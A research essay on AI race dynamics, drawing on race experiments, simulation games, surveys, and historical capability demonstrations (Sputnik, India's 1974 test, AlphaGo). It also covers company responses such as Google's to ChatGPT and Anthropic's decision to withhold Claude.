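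Players earned a small amount in each round. If both chose Safe, they got 1 unit each, and if both chose Unsafe, they got 2 each. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player got 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. A much larger prize of 100 units, worth £2, went to whoever had taken the most steps by the end, and tied players split it.

A player who lost the race faced no penalty for playing Unsafe. A player who won or tied could suffer a setback that wiped out all earnings from the race. The probability of a setback was the share of rounds the player had played Unsafe multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. With a 60% maximum, a winner who had played Unsafe in half the rounds had a 30% chance of losing those earnings.

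The paper's formulas give the expected earnings, in units, of players who never change their choice:

| Maximum risk | Both Safe | Both Unsafe | Unsafe against a Safe rival | Safe against an Unsafe rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61.2 | 109.4 | 5.4 |
| 60% | 59 | 27.2 | 48.6 | 5.4 |
| 90% | 59 | 6.8 | 12.2 | 5.4 |

If both players had to stick to one choice for the whole race, Unsafe would give a player the higher payoff at 10%, whatever the rival did. At 60% and 90%, each player would do best to match the rival, even though two Unsafe players would end up far worse off than two Safe ones.

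But players could switch between rounds, which changes the best reply. Against an always-Safe rival, playing Unsafe once and Safe from then on earns more than playing Safe throughout, because the player wins by half a step with little risk of a setback. Against an always-Unsafe rival at 90%, playing Safe once and Unsafe afterwards earns more than playing Unsafe throughout. The player stays half a step behind and loses the prize, but a loser cannot suffer a setback.

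The results supported neither of the hypotheses that Fernández Domingos and Han registered before collecting data. They expected people to play more safely when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, but both groups chose Unsafe about 56% of the time from the second round on. They also expected people's appetite for risk, measured beforehand by a choice among six gambles, to predict Unsafe play, but it did not.

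The researchers added the 10% group later, after seeing that players were not behaving as their original model predicted. That group chose Unsafe 64% of the time, significantly more often than the other groups in a simple comparison. But the groups played on different dates, and South Africans made up 69% of the 10% group and 23% of the 60% group. In the paper's regressions, which control for nationality, age and sex, the groups did not differ significantly.

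The paper's other findings on players' behaviour are exploratory, meaning that researchers looked for patterns after seeing the data. The clearest pattern is that players tended to copy their opponent's last move. In a regression that also includes each player's first move and interactions between the predictors, the coefficient on the opponent's last move is 0.607 (p = 0.002). For a player who had just played Safe and was in an average position, the odds of switching to Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high if the opponent had just played Unsafe. Fear of losing could explain this, but so could a calculation of the payoffs, since from the second round on, matching an Unsafe rival usually gives the higher payoff.

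People who opened with Unsafe had about a third higher odds of choosing it later (coefficient 0.291, p below 0.05). When the regression also includes the previous round's moves and the state of the race, the coefficient drops to about 0.21 and is no longer significant at the 5% level.

### How much race position mattered

The paper's title presents falling behind as the main factor, but the evidence for that is weaker than the evidence on opponents' moves. In the simplest regression that includes race position, players who were further ahead were slightly more likely to play Unsafe (coefficient 0.106, p below 0.1). The sign changes only when the effect of position can vary with what both players did in the previous round. The coefficient is then −0.238 (p = 0.113), or −0.296 (p = 0.048) if the regression also includes the first move. That last, barely significant result is the only significant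 effect in the title's direction among the four regressions that include position.

Even that coefficient applies only after a round in which both players chose Safe. Adding the relevant terms gives the effect of being one step further ahead in each situation. A negative number means leaders played more safely than laggards.

| Choices in the previous round | Without first move | With first move |
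|---|---|---|
| Both Safe | −0.238 | −0.296 |
| Player Safe, rival Unsafe | −0.037 | −0.078 |
| Player Unsafe, rival Safe | +0.210 | +0.170 |
| Both Unsafe | +0.249 | +0.205 |

Players chose Unsafe 58% of the time overall, so both players chose Safe in fewer than half of the rounds. After a player's own Unsafe move, the estimates are reversed, with leaders taking more risk than laggards. The paper gives significance tests for the top row but not for the sums in the other rows.

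Both findings have weaker support in the mixed-effects regression that Fernández Domingos and Han had planned in advance, which allows each pair its own general level of Unsafe play. Neither race position (p = 0.064) nor the opponent's last move (p = 0.057) is significant at the 5% level, and the coefficient for the opponent's last move falls to 0.282. Players may still have copied each other, because a pair's general level may itself result from copying in earlier rounds.

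Players got ahead by playing Unsafe, so their position in the race partly reflected their own past choices, a problem that no choice of regression solves. Fernández Domingos and Han accept that their coefficients are associations, not causal effects. To measure the effect of falling behind, experimenters would have to assign head starts at random.

The rules also gave laggards a reason to gamble, because only a winner could suffer a setback. A laggard in Armstrong's model similarly has nothing to lose, but a disaster in that model hurts everyone, whereas a setback under these rules hurt only the player who had taken the risk.

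### Role-playing the race to advanced AI

Simulation games add elements that the paired race leaves out, such as governments, secrecy, theft and negotiation. In *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024) drew lessons from 43 sessions of Intelligence Rising, a tabletop game they helped design. They ran the sessions between September 2020 and July 2024. Four teams usually play the United States, China and a large technology company from each. Each turn represents two years, in which a team picks two policy actions and divides its research effort among projects on a "technology tree". It may keep either decision secret. A facilitator decides what happens, sometimes with dice. The last level of the tree is an AI as transformative as farming or the steam engine.

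Most sessions had 8 to 12 players. The hosts included AI companies, insurers, think tanks, universities and student groups, and five sessions took place at conferences of the effective altruism movement, where many people already worry about AI. At least 39 of the 43 games included someone working in, or training for, AI development or governance. The list of hosts has no category for governments, so the people playing officials were mostly not officials themselves.

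Visible progress seems to have strongly affected the companies in the game. When all research was public, a race between them "almost always" followed. Several companies often reached the final level in the same turn, in some cases after one published a basic breakthrough. Publication therefore seems to have given rivals something to build on, as well as showing them that a breakthrough was possible.

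In "quite a few" games, a government and its allied company that had fallen behind attacked the leader to stop it from finishing, rather than speeding up themselves. They had learned of the leader's progress from public research or by spying. Theft of model weights or research secrets was among the most common events, and late in a game it could erase a lead in one turn. A leader that relied on secrecy therefore also needed strong computer security.

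Gruetzemacher and colleagues also noticed that a build-up of military force was sometimes less destabilising than a build-up of hacking power. They suggest this may be because armies grow in public, while hacking power can grow in secret. If they are right, visibility can calm rivals as well as alarm them, perhaps depending on whether what they see is a threat they can measure or a prize they might lose.

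In almost every game, facilitators explicitly offered the team about to deploy the most advanced AI a chance to wait for safety reasons, and no team took it. Many of the players knew the safety arguments well and had made them to the other teams. The result is striking, but players who have spent an afternoon trying to win have little reason to stop on the last turn, and deploying an unsafe AI in a game harms no one.

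These games are good at producing possibilities that a planner had not considered, but they cannot establish how likely any of them is. The evidence comes from three facilitators' memories, supplemented by written records for 17 of the 43 games. The same three people designed the game, ruled on players' moves and co-wrote the paper, and they acknowledge that this may have pushed stories in particular directions. Some results were partly built in. For example, they designed the game so that companies would outrun governments that failed to act early, which helps explain why governments often lagged. They also did not assign some games to public research and others to secret research, so the "almost always" finding has no comparison group.

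### Showing people what AI can do

Survey experiments do have comparison groups. *Rage Against the Machine* (Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia, 2024) is the closest they have come to a randomised capability demonstration. In July 2023, the study recruited 1,041 working-age British adults with ChatGPT accounts, though 23% said they never used it. All did three office tasks: improving an email about a workplace dispute, judging which of two opposing texts was more persuasive, and answering questions about a difficult passage. A random 504 were encouraged to use ChatGPT, and the other 537 were told not to.

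Using ChatGPT made people more positive about AI, although the researchers had predicted the opposite. Those who used it were 7 to 10 percentage points less likely to call AI a serious threat to humanity or to say that the government should limit some forms of it, and 5 to 8 points more likely to see it as beneficial. They were no more worried about their own jobs, but they wanted more government-provided training. Since even the control group had some idea of what ChatGPT could do, complete novices might have reacted more strongly.

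People who read about harmful uses reacted the opposite way. In *Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns* (2024), which reports experiments with American respondents, reading about deceptive uses of AI in elections significantly increased support for stopping AI development and use completely. Even in one control group, 39% of Republicans and 28% of Democrats supported this. Those who read about deception also wanted stricter oversight and preferred that regulators put safety before innovation.

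People wanted less regulation after using AI for something helpful and more after reading about AI deceit. Framing may explain the difference, but the studies also differ in country, sample and date, and in whether participants used AI or read about it. A proper test of framing would show everyone the same capability and vary only the presentation.

Merely informing people about technological risk has had mixed effects. Haslberger and colleagues cite an experiment in Spain by Gallego and others, in which such information raised support for slowing technological change but not for compensating those who lose out. They also cite Zhang, who found that information about automation changed people's factual beliefs but not their policy preferences.

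A poll by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a campaign group that also helped fund Han's research on AI races, found that Americans who knew more about current AI capabilities were more likely to support stronger regulation. This appears to be the reverse of the ChatGPT result, but people who already worry about AI may read more about it, so polls cannot settle the question.

Other experiments measure support for regulation without varying what people know about AI's abilities. In *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), respondents chose between proposed regulations that differed at random in purpose, who drafted them and whether they were national or international. Bottan and Preuss (2026), in *AI Beliefs and Policy Preferences*, registered a trial with 1,500 planned participants, some of whom would see the words "Thinking about the advances in AI tools…" before answering questions,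 including some about AI regulation. The registration, last updated on 18 June 2026, contains no results. Reminding people that AI is advancing is also a much weaker treatment than showing them AI doing something new.

No published experiment appears to have shown officials an AI capability and then measured their support for spending or regulation. The closest is *Narratives and expert information in agenda-setting*, a field experiment in which Schiff and Schiff (2023) worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 US state legislative offices. Some offices received a story about AI policy, some received expert information, and a control group received only background on the think tank. Engagement was 34% higher than in the control group for stories and 28% higher for expert information.

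Legislators engaged with emailed arguments about ethics as much as with those about the economy, and LSE's *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (2024) adds that this was true regardless of party. So officials' attention does not seem to depend on whether the sender talks about competitiveness or harm. But engaging with an email does not mean an office has decided to fund or restrict anything, and the emails did not demonstrate any AI capability.

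### The missing experiment

In the paired race, both players saw each other's moves, earnings, risk and progress throughout. They also knew from the start that Unsafe development was possible and exactly how fast it was. A player could therefore learn that a rival had taken a risk, but not that a rival had done something previously thought impossible. No pair raced without seeing each other's progress, so the experiment cannot show whether seeing it made players less careful.

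A direct test would hide the rival's progress from players and reveal a breakthrough at a random time, or not at all. Experimenters could then compare how much risk players took, and how soon they matched the breakthrough, with and without the news. They could also describe the same breakthrough to some players as a scientific result and to others as a bid for supremacy. Some players would need to get only the news and others the news and part of the method, because either the news or the method may cause a real laboratory to speed up.

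## Historical cases of demonstrations called peaceful or scientific

No laboratory has run that experiment, but governments have several times shown rivals a new capability while calling it scientific or peaceful, and in 2016 a company did much the same with a board game. These cases have no control group, so judging a demonstration's effect depends heavily on knowing what the rivals were already doing. It also helps to know why someone would reveal a capability they could keep secret, which political scientists have studied mostly in cases involving weapons.

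### Why states reveal secret capabilities

Most weapons still work once an enemy knows about them. *Invisible Doomsday Machines* (Green and Long, 2017) calls the exceptions clandestine capabilities. These depend on a weakness that the enemy could fix once aware of it, such as a flaw in its missile-control software. A state that keeps such a capability secret deters nobody with it. If the state claims to have it without giving proof, the enemy may not believe the claim, but proof may lead the enemy to repair the flaw.

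*Conceal or Reveal?* (Green and Long, 2020) argues that a state can benefit from revealing capabilities of this kind in a long peacetime competition, though scholars had mostly assumed that states hide them. The benefit depends on how unique the capability is, meaning whether the state has another way to do the same job, and on how well the adversary can respond once it knows.

| | Adversary can respond easily | Adversary can respond only slowly or at great cost |
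|---|---|---|
| The state has no substitute | Conceal | Mixed |
| The state has substitutes | Mixed | Reveal |

CANOPY WING was an alleged American programme of the early 1980s for disrupting Soviet military command. According to Green and Long, the United States kept it secret because the Soviet Union could probably have fixed the weaknesses it targeted fairly easily. In contrast, the Reagan administration revealed in 1983 that the United States could listen to Soviet air defence radio, to prove that Moscow was lying about how it had shot down a Korean airliner. This ability was useful but hardly unique, and the Soviet air defence forces were likely to resist an expensive overhaul of their communications.

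The main case in the 2020 article is the American hunt for Soviet submarines carrying nuclear missiles, which Long described in the International Security podcast *Concealing and Revealing Clandestine Military Capabilities* (2021). In the 1960s the US Navy could find these submarines, which gave it a warning of war that it could hardly get any other way. American officials kept the ability secret because they expected the Soviet Union to counter it easily if it found out. Then John Walker, a spy in the US Navy, revealed it to the Soviet Union. The Soviet Union began to deploy missiles with a much longer range and kept the submarines that carried them near home, where its own forces could protect them.

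By the 1980s the United States had regained some of the ability, and its admirals talked about it openly, including to Congress. They had become confident that Soviet industry would struggle to build truly quiet submarines. A former American policymaker told Green and Long that the aim was to show the Soviets a "mountain" of military and industrial strength too high to climb.

The American decisions fit the theory well, but it is less clear how much the disclosures changed Soviet behaviour. Holmes (2020), in *Article Review 145*, points out that keeping submarines near home also suited a long-standing Soviet preference for defence, and that better missiles made it possible. Soviet designers had begun work on a longer-range missile by 1964, before Walker started spying, so his leak cannot have prompted it. The leak may have had more effect on making Soviet submarines quieter. *Is America’s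 Dominance Below the Seas Coming to an End?*, from the Washington defence think tank CSBA, dates the decline of the American advantage to the mid-1970s and attributes it both to Walker's information and to quieting technology that the Soviet Union got elsewhere. For the 1980s, Long judges the disclosures "fairly effective", but an American policymaker's account of American aims cannot establish what Soviet planners would otherwise have built.

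Long is more doubtful about revealing a capability in a crisis, because the adversary may back down, repair its weaknesses and return to the dispute two years later. A formal model by the Futures Lab at CSIS, another Washington think tank, supports a more favourable view. In The Republic of Agora's (2024) description of the model, a state in a crisis might reveal a new capability to replace direct military pressure, restrain a risk-taking rival or make up for setbacks elsewhere. These views are compatible if revealing the capability helps immediately but the adversary later adapts.

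Both of Green and Long's variables concern countermeasures. In an exchange with them, Allison, Herzog and colleagues (2020), in *Correspondence*, discuss a different risk, proliferation, which they call technological diffusion. A country that learns its submarines are audible can make them quieter or build its own listening network. Quieter submarines cancel the leader's advantage over one rival, whereas imitation can spread the capability to countries outside the original rivalry. A state that considers only countermeasures might therefore reveal a capability that is hard to counter but easy to copy.

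That risk is especially relevant to AI. Each software flaw that a model such as Claude Mythos Preview finds is clandestine in Green and Long's sense, because a patch removes it. But patching one flaw does not stop the model from finding others, and a rival's most useful response may be to build a similar model.

Montgomery (2019) argues in *Signals of strength* that announcing a capability may not be enough, because outsiders find a state's strength hard to judge. To deter an enemy or reassure an ally, the state may have to show that the capability works. Earlier scholars had typically treated demonstrations as a way to win prestige or to communicate a state's interests and resolve.

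What observers see may still mislead them. Holmes recalls the strategist Edward Luttwak's observation that Soviet warships carried their missiles, guns and antennae on deck, while American ships stored missiles inside the hull. The Soviet ships looked more formidable, although the American technology was far better.

A country can show that a technology works without revealing how. According to Green and Long, the United States let the Soviet Union learn in the 1980s that stealth aircraft were real while feeding it false information about how they worked. In 1988 the CIA had no evidence of a Soviet system to counter stealth aircraft.

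Some demonstrators want their rivals to react. In *Selective Disclosure*, Mahnken (2020) recommends that the United States consider revealing certain capabilities, including technological dead ends it never means to deploy, to provoke China and Russia into wasting money. A rival's heavy spending after a demonstration therefore does not always mean that the demonstrator misjudged its audience. None of the three demonstrations below appears to have been intended to provoke wasteful spending.

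### Three demonstrations and their harmless purposes

| | Stated purpose | What rivals inferred | What they did | What they were already doing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sputnik, 1957 | Research for an international scientific year | Soviet rockets could reach the United States | The United States reorganised its space effort and paid for more science education | Building long-range missiles and a satellite |
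| India's nuclear test, 1974 | Civil uses such as mining and earth-moving | India could make a bomb | Canada ended nuclear aid, exporters tightened their rules and Pakistan hurried | Exporters were drafting controls, and Pakistan had a weapons programme |
| AlphaGo, 2016 and 2017 | A board game and AI research | AI was advancing faster than expected, with an American-owned company ahead | China published a national plan to lead the world in AI by 2030 | China had been making AI policy since 2015 |

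### Sputnik

On 4 October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. Both superpowers had promised satellites for the International Geophysical Year, a programme of joint research on the Earth that ran from July 1957 to the end of 1958. The scientific purpose was genuine, but Sputnik flew on the R-7, a rocket that Soviet engineers had designed to deliver a nuclear warhead to another continent.

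Americans could see the military significance of Sputnik without trusting what Moscow said about its intentions. Amateurs could pick up the satellite's radio signal as it passed overhead. A rocket that could put 84 kilograms into orbit could also send a weapon a very long way, and a month later the Soviet Union launched a second satellite that weighed about 500 kilograms and carried a dog.

The Soviet Union had already presented the same rocket as a weapon. In late August 1957 its news agency announced the successful test of an intercontinental ballistic missile that could reach any part of the globe. The American public paid much less attention to that announcement than to the satellite. The two events are close to a comparison of one capability under two labels, military and scientific. But the difference in reaction is better evidence for Montgomery's argument about credibility than for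 any effect of the label, because the public had no way to check the August claim, whereas anyone could verify the satellite.

The United States responded quickly to Sputnik. In 1958 the government created NASA and the Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency, and Congress passed a large programme of support for education in science, mathematics and foreign languages. The path to the Moon was less direct. President Eisenhower resisted an expensive race, and President Kennedy set the goal of a landing in May 1961, weeks after the Soviet Union had put the first man into orbit. CNAS (2017), an American security policy think tank, gives the simpler, popular account that Sputnik spurred the United States into a frenzy of research and investment that eventually put people on the Moon.

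The United States had also started much of the work before Sputnik. In 1955, Eisenhower gave long-range missiles top priority, and his government announced plans for a scientific satellite. The Air Force was secretly developing satellites to photograph the Soviet Union. Supporters of federal education funding had been making their case for years, and Sputnik gave them an argument that Congress found hard to reject.

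The US government's decision to let the Army launch a satellite can be tied more firmly to the Soviet launches. The Army had a rocket that could probably have put a small satellite into orbit, and it had flown an early version in September 1956. But the government had given the job to a separate Navy project and would not let the Army try. It reversed that decision in November 1957, after the second Sputnik, and the Army launched Explorer 1 on 31 January 1958. The United States caught up within four months of the first Sputnik because it already had most of the technology.

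American observers correctly believed that the Soviet Union could build a missile with intercontinental range, but many greatly overestimated how many it had. The R-7 was a poor weapon that took hours to prepare, and the Soviet Union deployed only a handful. Observers could not have learned this from seeing Sputnik in orbit. The overestimate that Emery-Xu and colleagues describe grew partly from Soviet boasts, which Sputnik made easier to believe.

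### India's peaceful nuclear explosion

On 18 May 1974 India exploded a nuclear device under the Rajasthan desert and called it a "peaceful nuclear explosion". The phrase was already in common use. Both the United States and the Soviet Union had programmes to use nuclear explosives for jobs such as digging canals and extracting gas. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, which India had not signed, promised to share any benefits with members that had no nuclear weapons. But it also forbade those members to make nuclear explosive devices of any kind, because a device made for digging canals could also be used as a weapon.

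India had made the plutonium in a reactor that Canada had supplied, using heavy water from the United States, and had promised to use both only for peaceful purposes. The Indian government used the label "peaceful" to argue that the explosion was consistent with this promise, but American officials had rejected that interpretation in 1970, and Canada had done the same in 1971, years before the test.

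Canada suspended nuclear cooperation with India within days of the test and later ended it. The United States criticized India only mildly in public and kept supplying fuel for an Indian power station. The peaceful label may have softened the American response slightly, but Henry Kissinger, the secretary of state, also wanted to repair relations with India, and public criticism could not undo the test. The United States could therefore have responded the same way even if it believed India had built a bomb.

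India did not test again until 1998, which is some evidence that it was not rushing to build an arsenal, but restraint after a test does not make the device peaceful. Raja Ramanna, the physicist who led the work, said in 1997 that the device had been a bomb and that the test had not been all that peaceful.

From 1975 the main exporters of nuclear technology met in London to agree on common rules. The group began with seven governments, including the United States and the Soviet Union, and became known as the Nuclear Suppliers Group. The guidelines it published in 1978 required buyers of listed equipment or material to promise not to use it for any nuclear explosive device. They made no exception for peaceful devices, so buyers who accepted these terms could no longer use India's argument that its explosion was peaceful.

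The content of that rule is better evidence of the 1974 test's influence than the timing, because the rule closed the gap that India had exposed. The group traces its origin to the test, but a separate committee of exporters had been working since 1971 on a list of items that should require international inspections. It published the list a few months after the test. French and West German plans to sell plants that could produce bomb material had also alarmed Washington. Some tightening would probably have happened without India, though perhaps later and with fewer countries taking part.

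India's 1974 nuclear test added urgency to Pakistan's bomb programme but did not start it. In January 1972, more than two years before the test and shortly after India had defeated Pakistan in a war, Pakistan's leader, Zulfikar Ali Bhutto, told his scientists that he wanted a bomb. After the test, in September 1974, Abdul Qadeer Khan, a metallurgist working in the Netherlands, wrote to Bhutto to offer his help with enriching uranium. The Soviet bomb programme had likewise begun before Hiroshima and expanded after it.

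### AlphaGo and China's AI plan

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's subsidiary DeepMind, beat the South Korean master Lee Sedol by four games to one at Go, an ancient Chinese game with vastly more possible positions than chess. In May 2017, in China, it beat Ke Jie, the world's top player, in all three games. According to Quartz's *China got a wake-up call on AI*, people in 2014 still expected a machine to need another decade to reach this level. On 20 July 2017 China's cabinet, the State Council, released a plan to make the country the world's leading centre of AI innovation by 2030.

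AlphaGo was clearly built to play Go, but the Chinese authorities treated the second match as more than entertainment. They blocked live coverage, according to Axios' *China declares AI war with U.S* (2017), which called the result a humiliation for the Chinese champion.

The evidence that the matches changed policy comes largely from two unnamed professors who had advised the government on AI. According to Quartz, they told *The New York Times* that the defeats played a role in the plan. CNAS, citing the same newspaper, wrote that the games had galvanised Chinese politicians to invest. Axios also took its description of a "Sputnik moment" from the *Times*, so these reports do not independently confirm one another. The professors were well placed to know, but advisers who want money for their field also have reason to remember events that made it look urgent.

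Kai-Fu Lee, an investor who once ran Google's business in China, made the phrase famous. He described the match against Ke Jie as the Sputnik moment that set off Beijing's rush to catch up with the United States. The dates make this hard to accept, at least as an explanation of the government's actions. The first game took place on 23 May 2017, and DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017) dates the completion of the plan to 8 July, 46 days later, which is very little time to conceive a national strategy and get a large bureaucracy to agree on it.

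Mozur and Markoff's newspaper article *Is China Outsmarting America in A.I.?* (2017) described China's growing strength in the field on 27 May, the last day of Ke Jie's match. According to a passage reproduced in Slashdot's *Is China Outsmarting America in AI?*, two professors who had been consulted on a new multibillion-dollar programme said China was preparing it to fund ambitious projects, start-ups and academic research. Work on such a programme must have begun before the match did.

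The earlier match against Lee Sedol is a more plausible influence, since it came 16 months before the plan. But Chinese policy on AI is older than that too. Data Science Central, a blog, lists the steps:

- In June 2015 Premier Li Keqiang named AI as one of the main tasks of "Internet Plus", a policy for bringing the internet into traditional industries.
- In July 2015 the State Council included AI in its guideline for that policy.
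- In March 2016 AI appeared in the national five-year plan. The legislature approved this the day after the Lee Sedol match ended, but officials had been drafting it for much longer.

China Daily's *China unveils three-year program for artificial intelligence growth* (2016) reported in May 2016, two months after the match, that four government agencies had written a three-year plan devoted to AI. The plan's text suggests that it was not a response to the match. CSET's translation, *“Internet+” Artificial Intelligence Three-Year Action and Implementation Plan*, opens by stating that the plan carries out the State Council's 2015 guideline. Most of the plan concerns products such as smart homes, driverless cars, drones and wearable devices.

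AlphaGo might help to explain why China's AI policy became so much more ambitious, but it cannot explain why China had one. In 2016 the government wanted Chinese AI to be roughly level with the rest of the world by 2018. Fourteen months later, in 2017, it wanted to lead the world by 2030, with an industry worth $150 billion, and it set out military uses as well. The professors' testimony is evidence that the Go matches contributed to this change.

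In the same period, the White House also published a report on the future of AI and a national strategy for AI research, both in October 2016. The opening of the Chinese plan mentions developed countries issuing their own AI strategies, so its drafters were certainly watching foreign governments as well as foreign companies. By December 2016, people at the Chinese Academy of Engineering were using the phrase "AI 2.0", which recurs throughout the plan's research agenda.

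*China's Plan to 'Lead' in AI* (Creemers, Triolo and colleagues, 2017), an analysis published 12 days after the plan came out, explains the plan without mentioning AlphaGo. Creemers placed the plan in a long tradition of central planning, in which officials look to science and technology to close the gap between what the country needs and what it can produce. Triolo and Graham Webster pointed to the Ministry of Science and Technology, which was losing influence and stood to gain from a large programme under its control. Neither explanation rules out an effect from the AlphaGo matches, since a ministry that already wanted such a programme could have used them to argue for it.

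The plan's effect is also uncertain. New America's *From Riding a Wave to Full Steam Ahead* (2018) argues that the government was building on a surge of private investment that was already well under way. After the plan appeared, the state chose four companies as a "national team" and gave each a field, such as driverless vehicles for Baidu and medical imaging for Tencent, but none of these projects was new. Earlier national drives for big data and connected devices had faded. Even if AlphaGo influenced the plan, its effect on Chinese AI would depend on how much the plan added to what these companies were doing anyway.

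### What a benign label can change

Calling a demonstration peaceful or scientific can affect how a rival judges the other side's intentions and what the rules permit in response, but it has little effect on how the rival judges the other side's capability. Observers tracked Sputnik by radio, recorded India's nuclear explosion on seismographs, and studied AlphaGo's moves one by one, all without having to accept the demonstrator's description of the event.

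In the two older cases, the peaceful and military versions of the capability also used much the same technology. A rocket needs similar power and control to launch a satellite or a warhead, and a nuclear explosive works the same way whatever its purpose. A demonstration of a harmless use reveals more about a harmful one when the two have more in common. AlphaGo was further from any weapon. Its victory proved that a machine could learn to plan in a very complicated game with fixed rules and no hidden information, but nobody could tell from that how well similar methods would work in a war.

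Calling a programme peaceful is weak evidence of a country's intentions when a military programme can easily use the same label. Suppose an observer thinks a country's programme is equally likely to be peaceful or military. If every peaceful programme and 90% of military ones would call themselves peaceful, hearing the label should raise the observer's estimate that the programme is peaceful only from 50% to about 53%. If 80% of peaceful programmes but only 10% of military ones would accept intrusive inspections, the country's acceptance should raise the estimate from 50% to about 89%. These percentages are invented, but they illustrate why scholars of international relations pay more attention to "costly signals", which are harder to fake, than to labels any country can use.

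Calling a demonstration peaceful or scientific may not reassure rivals, even if everyone believes it. Intentions can change after the capability exists, and some rivals worry less about being attacked than about falling behind. AlphaGo is the clearest example, because its purpose was harmless. If it alarmed Chinese officials, the reason was presumably that a foreign company had done something important that no Chinese company had. Assuring them that it was only a game would not have addressed that worry. The choice of Go may have strengthened the reaction, since millions of people in China who had never read a research paper could understand what it meant for Ke Jie to lose.

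Calling a demonstration peaceful or scientific affects rules more than it affects rivals' fears. In 1957 nobody had settled whether a satellite, like an aircraft, needed permission to fly over a foreign country. No government formally protested when Sputnik did so, and its agreed scientific purpose gave them a reason not to. Donald Quarles, the deputy secretary of defence, told Eisenhower that the Russians had unintentionally done the United States a good turn by establishing freedom of passage in space. The peaceful presentation coincided with a calm response to the overflight, although the satellite also caused alarm about missiles. But the United States wanted the same freedom for its own spy satellites, so it had good reason to stay quiet whatever Moscow called the launch.

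A legal category can also disappear after someone stretches it. Because India called its nuclear explosion "peaceful", exporters stopped accepting that label for nuclear explosives, and countries with no interest in a bomb then faced stricter conditions when they bought nuclear technology. Anthropic presented a dangerous AI capability as defensive in Project Glasswing, its programme for giving software defenders access to Mythos Preview. A developer that does this has an interest in how others use the word "defensive".

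Japan is the best candidate for a country that calmed its rivals by presenting its space programme as peaceful. In 1969 its parliament resolved that Japan would use space only for peaceful purposes, and the next year it launched its first satellite. Over the following decades it built large solid-fuel rockets that it could in principle have turned into long-range missiles. Neighbouring countries sometimes voiced suspicion, but nobody imposed sanctions, and there was no reaction like the one to Sputnik. North Korea also described its satellite launch of December 2012 as peaceful, but the United Nations Security Council, which had already banned the country from any launch using ballistic missile technology, condemned it.

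Japan and North Korea used nearly the same label for related technology and got opposite responses. Japan had no nuclear weapons, let international inspectors into its nuclear plants and relied on the United States for its defence. North Korea had expelled inspectors and tested two nuclear devices. The label may have helped Japan a little, by giving its neighbours a commitment to hold it to, but these facts explain the different responses much better. None of the cases here shows that a peaceful label calmed rivals by itself.

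These comparisons probably exaggerate how often demonstrations cause alarm, whatever their label. People remember Sputnik and AlphaGo because they provoked large reactions, and they call later events "Sputnik moments" for the same reason. France became the third country to launch its own satellite in 1965, and Britain did so in 1971, without causing much alarm abroad. By then other countries had shown that it could be done, and neither launch put France or Britain ahead of the superpowers.

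## How competing AI firms and investors responded

Companies' responses are easier to date than states' responses because product launches happen on known days, share prices change by the minute, and listed companies report their spending every quarter. These records often show that a supposed response to a demonstration had begun before the demonstration took place.

### ChatGPT and Google

OpenAI released ChatGPT as a free website on 30 November 2022. Within weeks, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, declared a "code red", according to SiliconANGLE's *Report says Google is panicking over threat posed by OpenAI’s chatbot* (2022). Google feared that people would ask a chatbot questions they had previously typed into its search engine. ETCentric's *Google Taps Page and Brin to Take on ChatGPT for AI Search* adds that Pichai upended existing plans to speed up AI work. Business Insider's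 *Google called on cofounders Larry Page and Sergey Brin in ChatGPT fightback* (2023) reported that by January he had also asked for help from the two founders, who had stepped back in 2019. All three articles relay *The New York Times*, so they amount to one source, but Google's later actions are consistent with their account.

On 6 February 2023 Google announced Bard, its own chatbot. Search Engine Land calls the announcement rushed and notes that Microsoft had planned to unveil a version of its Bing search engine with ChatGPT the next day. Google may therefore have chosen the exact date more in response to Microsoft than to OpenAI. An advertisement for Bard contained a mistake about a space telescope, and shares in Alphabet, Google's parent company, fell about 8% on 8 February. Google opened Bard to the public in March, and in April it merged its two main AI research groups, Google Brain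 and DeepMind.

ChatGPT demonstrated demand for chatbots more than the capability to build them, which Google already had. Google researchers had published the transformer, the design behind ChatGPT's model, in 2017. Google's chatbot, Bard, ran on LaMDA, a language model that Google had shown in 2021 and that had caused controversy in 2022, when an engineer called it sentient (Fortune, 2023). Google learned from ChatGPT that the public would embrace a chatbot that often made things up, and that a company could offer one without ruining its reputation.

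In October 2025 Pichai said that without ChatGPT, Google would probably have launched its chatbot a few months later than it did. The estimate makes Google look good because it implies that the company was never far behind, but it is believable because Google already had LaMDA. If he is right, ChatGPT may have affected Google's priorities more than the chatbot's launch date, since Pichai might not have disrupted so many teams or called in the founders for a product that was on schedule.

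Despite Google's late start, its Gemini models led Sam Altman to declare a "code red" at OpenAI in December 2025, three years after ChatGPT had prompted Pichai to do the same at Google (Goldman, *Sam Altman declares ‘Code Red’ as Google’s Gemini surges*, 2025). By May 2026, 900 million people regularly used the Gemini chatbot, more than twice as many as a year earlier (The Philadelphia Inquirer, *How Google is starting to win the AI race*, 2026).

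### The model Anthropic kept back

Anthropic finished training the first version of its chatbot, Claude, in the summer of 2022, but its chief executive, Dario Amodei, decided not to release it. According to Perrigo's *Inside Anthropic*, Amodei wanted to continue safety testing and to avoid setting off a race to build bigger and perhaps more dangerous systems. OpenAI launched ChatGPT about three months later, and Anthropic released Claude to the public in March 2023.

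Amodei repeated this account on a podcast in February 2026. According to Tech Newsday's *Amodei says Anthropic had Claude before ChatGPT* (2026), he said Anthropic had worried that a release would start an arms race and leave too little time for safety work, and he called the decision "very commercially expensive". NDTV also reports that he feared other companies would launch models without proper safety checks.

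Anthropic's decision is the nearest thing on record to a withheld demonstration. It did not prevent a race, and at best delayed one by about three months. Amodei told Perrigo that he suspected he had been right, but that it was "not totally clear-cut". The decision was a costly signal. Anthropic probably gave up billions of dollars but gained credibility with people who worry about AI safety, many of whom took the decision as proof that the company would put safety before money.

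A single case can't show what withholding a model usually achieves, and this one has two further weaknesses. The explanation comes from Amodei, who has an interest in appearing principled, although it is easier to believe because the decision hurt his company. Anthropic also may not have kept the model secret. Some people in the field have speculated that OpenAI's staff heard about Claude and rushed to release ChatGPT in response, though nobody has published good evidence for this. If they are right, rumours about the withheld model helped start the race, much as rumours later prompted OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes problem.

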